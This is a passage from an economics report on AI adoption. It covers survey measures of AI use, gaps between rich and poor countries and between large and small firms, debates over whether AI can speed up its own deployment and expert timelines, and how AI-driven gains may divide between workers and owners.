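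Researchers could also follow the same firms for several years, as Damron did. If the J-curve is right, firms that spend heavily on reorganising should fall behind similar firms at first and overtake them later, while firms that only buy subscriptions should do neither. If the heavy spenders finish reorganising and still do no better, the theory is wrong for AI, or at least for the kind of reorganisation they chose.

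Share prices are weaker evidence. Investors should in principle pay more for a firm that has built a valuable asset, even if accountants don't record it. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study that found firms whose workers were highly exposed to AI gained about 5% in value relative to other firms in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. But those firms had not had time to reorganise, so the rise reflects investors' hopes.

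In early 2025, British executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.5% over three years. The executives' past forecasts of their firms' sales and employment one year ahead have been accurate, but they have no such record for AI. If the gain hasn't appeared by the spring of 2028, anyone who still blames the J-curve should have to show where the missing investment went and say when it will raise productivity.

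## How far AI has spread among people, firms and countries

Published estimates of AI use in the United States range from 17% to 78%, depending on who measures it and how they define use. Most rely on self-reported use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) gathers several surveys of individuals in a tracker last updated in November 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) summarises six months of responses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of workers and a survey of senior executives.

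Two other methods track behaviour. Ramp, which supplies payment cards to businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports the results. Microsoft uses data that its own software sends back, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices, as its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains. RYT9 (2026), in Thai, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), in Chinese, report Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026.

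| Who counts as a user | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults who say they use generative AI at work or at home | May 2026 | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Americans aged 15–64, from Microsoft's software data | April–June 2026 | 33% | 凤凰网 |
| People aged 15–64 worldwide, from the same data | April–June 2026 | 18.8% | RYT9 |
| American workers who say they use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
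| American firms that report using AI in any business function | December 2025–May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| American workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | over 50% | FRED Blog |

### Firms and workers

According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of the workforce. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of the total and employ 56% of workers.

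AI adoption can be correctly measured in several ways that give very different figures. In a hypothetical economy with 99 shops of five workers each and one company of 500, if the company and 17 of the shops use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 59% of all workers. If half of their staff use AI, then 29% of all workers use it.

When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census Bureau's survey answers by employment, the rate of AI use rose from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below what executives reported at about the same time. The weighted figure suggests that the question and who answers it matter at least as much as the mix of firms in each sample, which Allen considers the most important reason for the gap.

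The Census Bureau wrote its original question to capture significant use of AI, and Allen thinks respondents may still read it that way. About one in ten say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses it. Staff sometimes use AI before their employer adopts it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

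### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the last phrase to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements should have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reports that the share of firms using AI was 10% in September 2025 under the old survey wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. The old measure had grown by about four percentage points in the year to September, which is less than one point every two months, so nearly all of the jump came from the change in wording. The jump was largest in manufacturing, where the rate more than doubled, probably because factories are more likely to use AI in their offices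 than on the production line.

The break in the series can mislead in both directions. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large firms seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found that 40.7% of large firms used AI. Within the new series, use had risen by about a third, from about 30% in February 2026, but joining the old and new series would make it appear to have more than tripled.

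The Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% of all American firms with employees used AI in the last round before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. These shifts are smaller than the differences of up to 1.4 points between earlier rounds, so the new name has had no visible effect so far.

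### The United States at 62% and 33%

The survey figure for American adults is almost twice Microsoft's, although both describe the spring of 2026. The difference in age range is too small to explain the gap, and occasional users can't explain it either. Nearly 90% of the users in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker say they use AI every week and a quarter use it every day, so roughly 55% of adults are weekly users and 16% are daily users. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so its figure should be higher than the tracker's weekly figure, but it is more than 20 points lower.

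Some people probably overstate their use of AI, and people who agree to answer a survey about technology may be more enthusiastic about it than average. Self-reports can also be too low, because people may not count AI features built into other software. The surveys also disagree about use at work. Hartley and colleagues report a recent fall, while Gallup and the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming report a continuing rise towards 50%.

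Microsoft probably undercounts AI users. It has to estimate use on phones and computers that run other companies' systems, and an error in that adjustment affects the whole result. Its figure of 18.8% of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 comes to about a billion users for all products together. That seems too low, because OpenAI and Google each reported about a billion users in the summer of 2026, even allowing for people who use both and for users outside that age range. The survey is probably closer to the true level of use in the United States.

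Microsoft's method is more useful for comparing countries because it applies the same procedure to 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). The comparison holds only if the undercount is about equal everywhere. The undercount could be larger in countries where most people go online by phone, and Microsoft's figures would then exaggerate the gap between rich and poor countries.

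### AI and the personal computer

Generative AI has spread among American workers faster than computers did. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work, according to census figures that Goldschlag cites. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI. Computer use at work did not reach 49.8% until 1997. The 1984 figure includes people who used terminals connected to large central computers, so it overstates how far the personal computer had spread.

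Generative AI has still spread faster than computers did if we date its start to GPT-3 in 2020, which makes November 2025 its fifth year. A straight line between the two census dates puts computer use below 30% in its fifth year. Bick, Blandin and Deming also made the comparison for the internet, and found AI ahead of both.

But an employer in 1984 had to buy a machine for each desk, while chatbots needed no new equipment. It is fairer to compare AI with other services that arrived over an existing network. Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users, while ChatGPT passed a billion active users in under four. The share of adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to over 40% in 2010. AI has still spread faster than these services, but by a smaller margin.

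Microsoft, which sells AI, calls it the fastest-spreading technology in history because more than 1.2 billion people had used it in less than three years. The claim is plausible for first use, but the total includes people who tried AI only once. Firms have also adopted AI quickly by historical standards. A quarter of American firms used it within four years of ChatGPT's release, whereas 12% of American manufacturing plants had an industrial robot 60 years after a factory first installed one.

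### Rich countries and poor ones

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries and a Global South of developing ones. The next table gives its estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these estimates.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
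| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft emphasises the widening percentage-point gap in AI use between the North and the South, which is the better measure of who benefits now. If each user gains about the same, the average person in the North is further ahead of the average person in the South than a year ago.

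The ratio has hardly moved, because use has grown by nearly the same percentage in both groups. This is typical of the early part of an S-shaped curve when one group follows the other by a few years. If both rates doubled, to 57.6% and 32.4%, the ratio would stay the same and the gap would double to 25.2 points. The gap would start to close only when the North had few new users left to gain. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that poorer countries are falling behind permanently. Whether they catch up depends on use there levelling off as high as in the North, and a third of people in the South are still offline.

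The South's rate rose by 3.1 points in a little over a year. At that pace, it would need about four and a half years to reach the North's current level.

Microsoft's world average implies that about four fifths of working-age people, and about two thirds of AI users, live in the Global South. A developer that wants more customers therefore has good reason to serve poorer countries, even if each customer there pays less.

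Countries vary widely within both averages. In the second quarter of 2026 the United Arab Emirates reached 73.3% and Singapore 64.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%. The United States ranked 21st at 33.0%. Yet American firms have the highest adoption among the seven countries whose executives the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. Britain, Australia and Canada trail the United States on that measure but are ahead of it on Microsoft's measure of individual use.

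There are also large gaps within countries. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* estimates AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, a ratio of about 2.0, which is larger than the ratio between the Global North and Global South. Use was higher in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24, at 28.6% compared with 20.3% elsewhere, and some college towns matched the rates of the leading countries.

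### What holds poorer countries back

In Microsoft's figures, 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South have electricity, while 90.1% and 65.7% use the internet. In early 2026, about 31% of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. Counting only internet users lowers the North-South ratio in AI use from 1.8 to 1.3, so internet access would explain about half of the gap. The calculation is partly circular, though, because Microsoft uses each country's internet access to estimate its AI use.

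Skills may explain much of the rest. Microsoft reports that 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. Someone who has never searched for information online will probably find it hard to judge whether a chatbot's answer is right.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. The region has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres can run AI work. In India, 23% of formal firms use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States on the same measure, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. Unreliable electricity, slow broadband and weak adult literacy hold Indian firms back. For places with little bandwidth or computing power, the World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools built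 for a single task.

Language was an obstacle even in some rich countries. On a standard test of general knowledge, the model behind the first ChatGPT scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. By 2025, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other on a harder test. Microsoft credits such improvements for much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia. In South Korea, the share of users rose by 43% between early 2025 and early 2026, and ChatGPT usage rose sharply after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but Microsoft also mentions new national policies in Japan, and the effects are hard to separate. Many African languages lack the large bodies of online text that Japanese and Korean have, and the World Bank lists local-language data among the things the region needs.

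The price of heavy use is another barrier. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly salary and 10% of a $200 one. Developers charge businesses by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, so an agent that works all day costs far more than a few questions to a chatbot. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close this gap. One reason is that richer users buy more as prices fall. If the price falls by 90% and a firm in a rich country doubles its budget, it gets 20 times as many tokens as before, while a firm in a poor country with a fixed budget gets 10 times as many. Both are better off, but the gap between them has grown. There is no public data on token use by country, so nobody knows how wide the gap is.

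### Large firms and small ones

Willison averaged the six Census rounds up to early October 2026 and found AI use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. The four groups with fewer than 50 employees are all between 21% and 24%, and firms with one to four employees, at 23.3%, have a higher rate than those with five to nine.

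Large firms have higher adoption rates partly because they have more people who might use AI, and only a few need to do so for the firm to count as a user. If each worker at every firm had an independent 2% chance of using AI, a firm of five would have a 10% chance of containing a user and a firm of 50 would have a 64% chance. Allen adds that AI may matter less to a large firm that has adopted it than to a small one that has. The smallest firms have a higher adoption rate than their size would predict, perhaps because younger firms tend to be both small and active users.

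Large firms adopted AI first. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Use among the smallest firms was under 20% in the spring and has since started to rise. Ramp's payment data also show small companies lagging larger ones, although the data don't capture the use of free products.

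The FRED Blog notes that a firm's industry matters more than its size for AI use. In May 2026 the Census rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues found the highest rates, 50% to 60%, among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

### How deeply firms use it

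The Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in any of 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research. Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers mostly used it to write, analyse documents and look for information. In 66% of the firms using AI, it helped people with their tasks but did not take over any. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

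Workers also use AI lightly. In the November 2025 survey that Allen cites, 41% of workers used generative AI at work and 35% had used it in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. Daily use had grown by about a third in a year, roughly as fast as overall use, so the typical user was not using it much more heavily. Among executives the Atlanta Fed surveyed that month, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

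### What firms expect next

American firms expect AI use to keep growing slowly. In the Census Bureau's survey rounds between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms were using AI, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. The shares were about 14% and 17% among retailers, and 34% and 39% among finance and insurance firms.

Firms' forecasts of their AI use have become more accurate. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compares firms' expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were.

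Executives expect even less change over a longer period. Between May and July 2026, senior executives in seven countries gave their expectations for the next three years in the surveys behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI. Firms in most of the countries expected to use less generative AI but planned to use more machine learning for data processing and more robots. American, British and German firms expected the largest drops in generative AI use. Some firms may have tried chatbots and found little use for them. Others may expect the tools to become part of ordinary software that they no longer think of as generative AI.

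The two sets of forecasts start from very different levels of adoption. In the executives' surveys, more than two thirds of firms already use AI, so most further growth would have to come from firms using it more. In the Census data, three quarters of firms still do not use it, so growth could also come from new users, such as a small shop that adopts AI next year. Firms' six-month forecasts now have a record of accuracy, but their three-year forecasts do not yet, and executives who answered in mid-2026 had not seen the models released that autumn.

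## Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Firms expect to adopt AI slowly, and much of the delay comes from connecting it to old databases, rewriting procedures and training staff. People had to do all of this work for earlier technologies, but AI may be able to do some of it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, identifies three questions that divide forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. One is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. A person can expect AGI within a few years and still expect the economy to take decades to change.

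### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a powerful but "normal" technology, like electricity. Product development, adoption and reorganisation each have their own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough does little to shorten these later stages.

The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 applications in which organisations predict how a person will behave and make decisions on that basis, such as criminal risk scores and insurance pricing. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a small set of hand-picked variables, and none used a transformer.

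Simple models are easier to check before use. Epic's sepsis tool, which did badly in hospitals, had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in old records the tool was picking up diagnoses doctors had already made.

Organisations also have to learn by doing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe on real roads. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what firms can share, so many will have to go through such a loop separately.

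Supporters of faster adoption reply that competition will force companies to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the self-driving industry as a counterexample. The cautious Waymo came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence, fell behind and was due to shut down in 2025. But this is one industry with a handful of firms, and the result depended on regulators who could take a licence away, a power few regulators have over office software.

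In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor added that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. Narayanan developed the point in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in the same newsletter. The keynote separates four goals that people often run together: AI that builds its own successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Reaching one does not automatically bring the others. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials with thousands of patients that last 10 to 15 years.

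Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that none of this slows an attacker. Their argument about misuse relies on a separate claim, that defenders can prepare.

### The case that AI is different

AI companies can deliver a new capability to every customer at once, and sometimes they can remove the reason customers were not using it. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow adoption, but they also report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched models automatically. OpenAI could make this change because it controlled ChatGPT. It can't update a hospital's procedures in the same way.

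A second advantage is that AI might do its own integration. RAND's researchers describe the view that very capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests that developers could teach a model almost any job by paying people to be recorded at work and training on the recordings. This could capture much of the knowledge that firms never write down. However, the model would learn the job as people do it now, and electrification raised output mainly after factories changed how they worked.

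Critics also question whether past technologies are a good guide to AI. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, since the modest effects measured so far are consistent with both views.

The most ambitious claim is that AI will soon improve itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he expects machines to automate AI research from end to end, which he calls a "reluctant view". A summary by tomwong001 of Clark's essay, in *Recursive self-improvement*, gives odds above 60% that an AI system able to train its own successor will exist before the end of 2028. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's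 effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all AI systems.

### One lap of the loop

If AI speeds up its own adoption, it does so through a cycle in which each model helps to build, install and pay for the next. The table shows one round of this cycle.

| Step | What AI can contribute | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build a better model | Code, experiments, ideas | Chips, electricity, judgement about which results matter |
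| Connect it to a customer's systems | New software to replace or link old programs | Permission to open the customer's data, staff who know the unwritten rules |
| Reorganise the customer's work | Draft procedures and training material | Managers' decisions, staff time, sometimes union agreement |
| Get approval for risky uses | Paperwork, analysis of trial data | Trials on real patients or roads, a regulator's consent |
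| Use income and feedback for the next model | Sorting and learning from errors | Consent to share data, time for errors to appear, new data centres |

How much the cycle can speed up depends on the part of each round that AI cannot shorten. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and every new model halves the time of the next. The rounds would take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so an unlimited number would fit into two years. This is the reasoning behind the idea of an "intelligence explosion".

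Now suppose that 3 of the 12 months are fixed, because data centres take time to build and trials take time to run. Lap n then takes

3 + 9 / 2^(n−1) months

The first three laps take 12, 7.5 and 5.25 months, and later laps level off at just over 3 months each. Ten laps take four years. By then, progress is much faster than at the start but no longer accelerating.

The fixed part differs greatly between settings. An AI laboratory testing a coding model may have to wait only for a training run. If a medical system needs a new ten-year trial on every lap, the formula gives almost no acceleration. Capabilities could therefore improve very quickly inside laboratories while hospitals changed slowly. RAND's researchers note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until a company decided to release it.

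Even on the steps AI can speed up, each round of improvement may save less time than the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. It still forecasts changes in the next few years large enough to destabilise society.

### What AI has done with old software

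Old software is one of the barriers that supporters of slow adoption mention most. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, for example, lists integration into legacy systems alongside court cases, compliance and politics. During 2026, AI made the software barrier much lower.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took one engineer supervising Claude 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, with a team in support, did most of the work, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

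Estimates of time saved deserve some caution. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. But the tools have improved a great deal since then, and even allowing for an error of that size, 11 days is far less than rewriting half a million lines would normally take.

Rewriting software suits AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it to customers who will hold someone responsible. Writing code was only about a third of the job, so an engineer who could do it in no time would work 1.5 times as fast. A rewrite skips most of the deciding, so its speed is a poor guide to the speed of projects in which the customer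 does not yet know what to ask for.

New programs are harder to judge. Google said in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are a common student project with code available online, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor its agents' code. They still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

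AI companies still send people to install their products. Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on advice about pesticides. OpenAI has since set up a separate company to place such engineers inside client organisations, according to tomwong001's notes. This suggests that its models can't yet do the whole job. It also shows that developers think money can help solve the problem of slow integration, and each engineer may now be able to do far more integration work with AI agents. A useful measure would be engineer-hours per customer, which the companies do not publish.

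### What AI has done in AI research

Claude reportedly writes 70% to 90% of the code used to develop future models at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. The claim that a model "built itself" can also mean very different things. Narayanan argues that at one extreme, a model proposes small changes and a program keeps those that raise a score, which automated systems have done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide.

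Epoch AI tested some of that judgement in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard tests.

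The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and rated their own output above better work by people. These errors matter for self-improvement because an automated research programme needs a reliable way to identify its good results. A system that overrates its own flawed work will carry the mistakes into the next model unless an outside test catches them.

Other evidence points to faster progress. AI systems doing AI research may have contributed to the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, although a new method or a fix for an old mistake could also explain it.

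Narayanan said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great human discoveries. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis four months later is evidence against that claim. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan's wider argument that AI does best at work whose results others can verify, since mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Much AI research can also be verified when the goal is a faster or cheaper model, but decisions about which abilities a model should have can't be checked in the same way.

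### When experts expect it

The dates forecasters give depend heavily on what they are forecasting. RAND reports results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

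| Who | What they were forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI, by a fairly low standard | about 2033 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

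The 2050 and 2047 forecasts assume that the milestone arrives this century. The milestone is also demanding, since AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every such occupation, and a single profession where AI lags could delay it for years.

In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for machines that can do every task and for an economy that uses them for all work are 69 years apart. Some of that gap probably reflects an expectation of slow adoption, which would put many AI researchers closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than their technical forecasts suggest. Some of it comes from the wording, because rephrasing a question shifts the answers to such surveys by 10 to 15 years.

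The dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for machines that outperform people moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, one quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The expert medians near 2050 may therefore be too late, at least for work that is easy to check.

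People who follow the laboratories closely give much earlier dates. Mowshowitz (*AI #195*, 2026) wrote in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but added, "We also might not." Neither group has a record of correctly forecasting this kind of event.

### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, since their argument is about adoption. It also means that almost no laboratory announcement can refute them, and their forecast of "decades" cannot be proved wrong soon. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

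Some of their claims can be tested sooner. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A forecasting tournament could settle the forecasting question within a few years. A failed prediction would weaken their account of human ability more than their account of adoption.

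Reliability is a closer test of whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Narayanan's team measured whether agents give the same result twice, cope with small changes, recognise their own errors and fail safely. Over about two years, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose sharply. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks can take over those tasks, but if it fails at random 30% of the time, someone has to check all its work. If reliability began to improve as quickly as accuracy has, one of the main reasons for slow adoption would disappear.

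Software is the most direct test, because programmers took up AI early and can remove many obstacles themselves. Narayanan argues that even there, deep reorganisation has not really begun. If many companies stopped buying standard programs by about 2030 and had AI write their own, the thesis would have failed in the field most favourable to rapid change. Further rewrites like Bun's would not be enough to refute it, because they replace one program with an equivalent one.

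If the rapid view is right, installation should get faster as models improve. Suppose hospitals needed 24 months in 2024 to bring a new AI tool from contract to routine use. If similar tools still need 20 months in 2028, AI will have done little to speed up its own adoption, however capable it has become. If they need only three, the old pace will no longer hold. RAND's researchers think the dispute may be hard to settle gradually, since today's delays are weak evidence about far more capable systems. Measuring the same kind of installation every year would at least show whether it is getting faster.

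RAND's researchers suggest two warning signs that would call for shorter forecasts: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. The Bun rewrite, which one engineer supervised, came close to the first. Only the laboratories have the data to check whether the second has appeared.

### Hospitals, courts and building sites

AI's success in software will carry over to other work to the extent that the work involves writing software. A hospital can replace an old patient-records program sooner if AI can rewrite half a million lines of code in days. But faster coding does not shorten approval, trials, or the time doctors need to learn when to trust the new system.

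Doctors can also adopt AI without giving up their jobs. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. Narayanan reports that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that their numbers have grown, partly because cheaper scans increase demand.

Speeding up one part of a process can lengthen the queue for another. This could happen in courts. AI has made it much easier to file a lawsuit, which Narayanan thinks is good for lawyers' employment. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year and can decide 1,000. If AI raises filings by 20% and judges work no faster, the backlog grows by 200 cases a year. AI could help judges too, but someone would first have to decide how far a court may rely on it, and a losing party could appeal on that point.

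Construction depends on equipment as well as permission. If a building takes 2 months to design, 4 to get through planning and 8 to put up, instant design would save 2 of the 14 months. theahura expects robots to take over physical work as well, because investors are putting a lot of money into them. That may happen, but somebody has to manufacture, deliver and insure each robot, and earlier industrial robots spread slowly.

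Within each sector, people will probably first adopt the uses they can check quickly. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, including those who used it to turn dictated notes into text. Only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor can correct a bad transcript in seconds, but may not discover a wrong diagnosis until the patient gets worse.

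## How the gains divide between workers, owners and countries

A clinic that uses AI to type up its doctors' dictated notes saves time on every patient. It can see more people, charge less, pay its staff more, employ fewer typists or keep the difference as profit. Each choice benefits different people. When millions of firms make such choices, they change how income is divided between workers and owners, and between countries.

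### Tasks lost, costs saved and tasks created

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm gives to people or to machines, whichever costs less. If software takes over typing at a clinic, typists lose work (the displacement effect). The clinic also becomes cheaper to run, so it may treat more patients and need more nurses (the productivity effect). Someone also has to check the software's transcripts, which is a new task (the reinstatement effect). According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), nobody can yet tell whether AI's net effect on employment will be positive or negative.

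All of these effects work through one equation:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

Displacement lowers the share of national income that goes to workers, new tasks raise it, and cost savings raise output per worker.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987 displacement cut demand for American labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 the loss from displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. By these estimates, the two effects together cut labour demand by about 10% over those thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share, so a rise in employers' market power would also appear as automation in their estimates. New tasks have certainly mattered, though, since David Autor and colleagues found that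 about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Workers lose most from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Machines then take over tasks that make up 10% of all costs, so the labour share falls to 50%. If the machines do those tasks 30% more cheaply, output rises by about 3% and total pay falls to 51.5. If they do them 90% more cheaply, output rises by about 9% and total pay falls to 54.5.

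This arithmetic leaves out the investment that follows. Firms buy more machines as machine prices fall, which gives each worker more equipment. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019) that average wages must rise in the long run if labour is the only scarce input, firms compete freely, and machines get cheaper relative to the goods people buy. AI may not meet these conditions, because chips and electricity are also scarce and a few companies sell the strongest models.

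### Who gets a 20% rise in output

Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 120 in a country where workers used to receive 60 and owners 40. The next table shows how the gains to workers and owners depend on the labour share.

| Labour share afterwards | Total pay | Change | Owners' income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72 | +20% | 48 | +20% |
| 55% | 66 | +10% | 54 | +35% |
| 50% | 60 | none | 60 | +50% |
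| 45% | 54 | −10% | 66 | +65% |

If the country becomes a fifth richer and the labour share falls to 50%, owners take the whole gain. If the number of workers has also grown by 5%, the average worker earns nearly 5% less. North Carolina's electrified factories resembled the 55% row, because wages rose even though the labour share fell.

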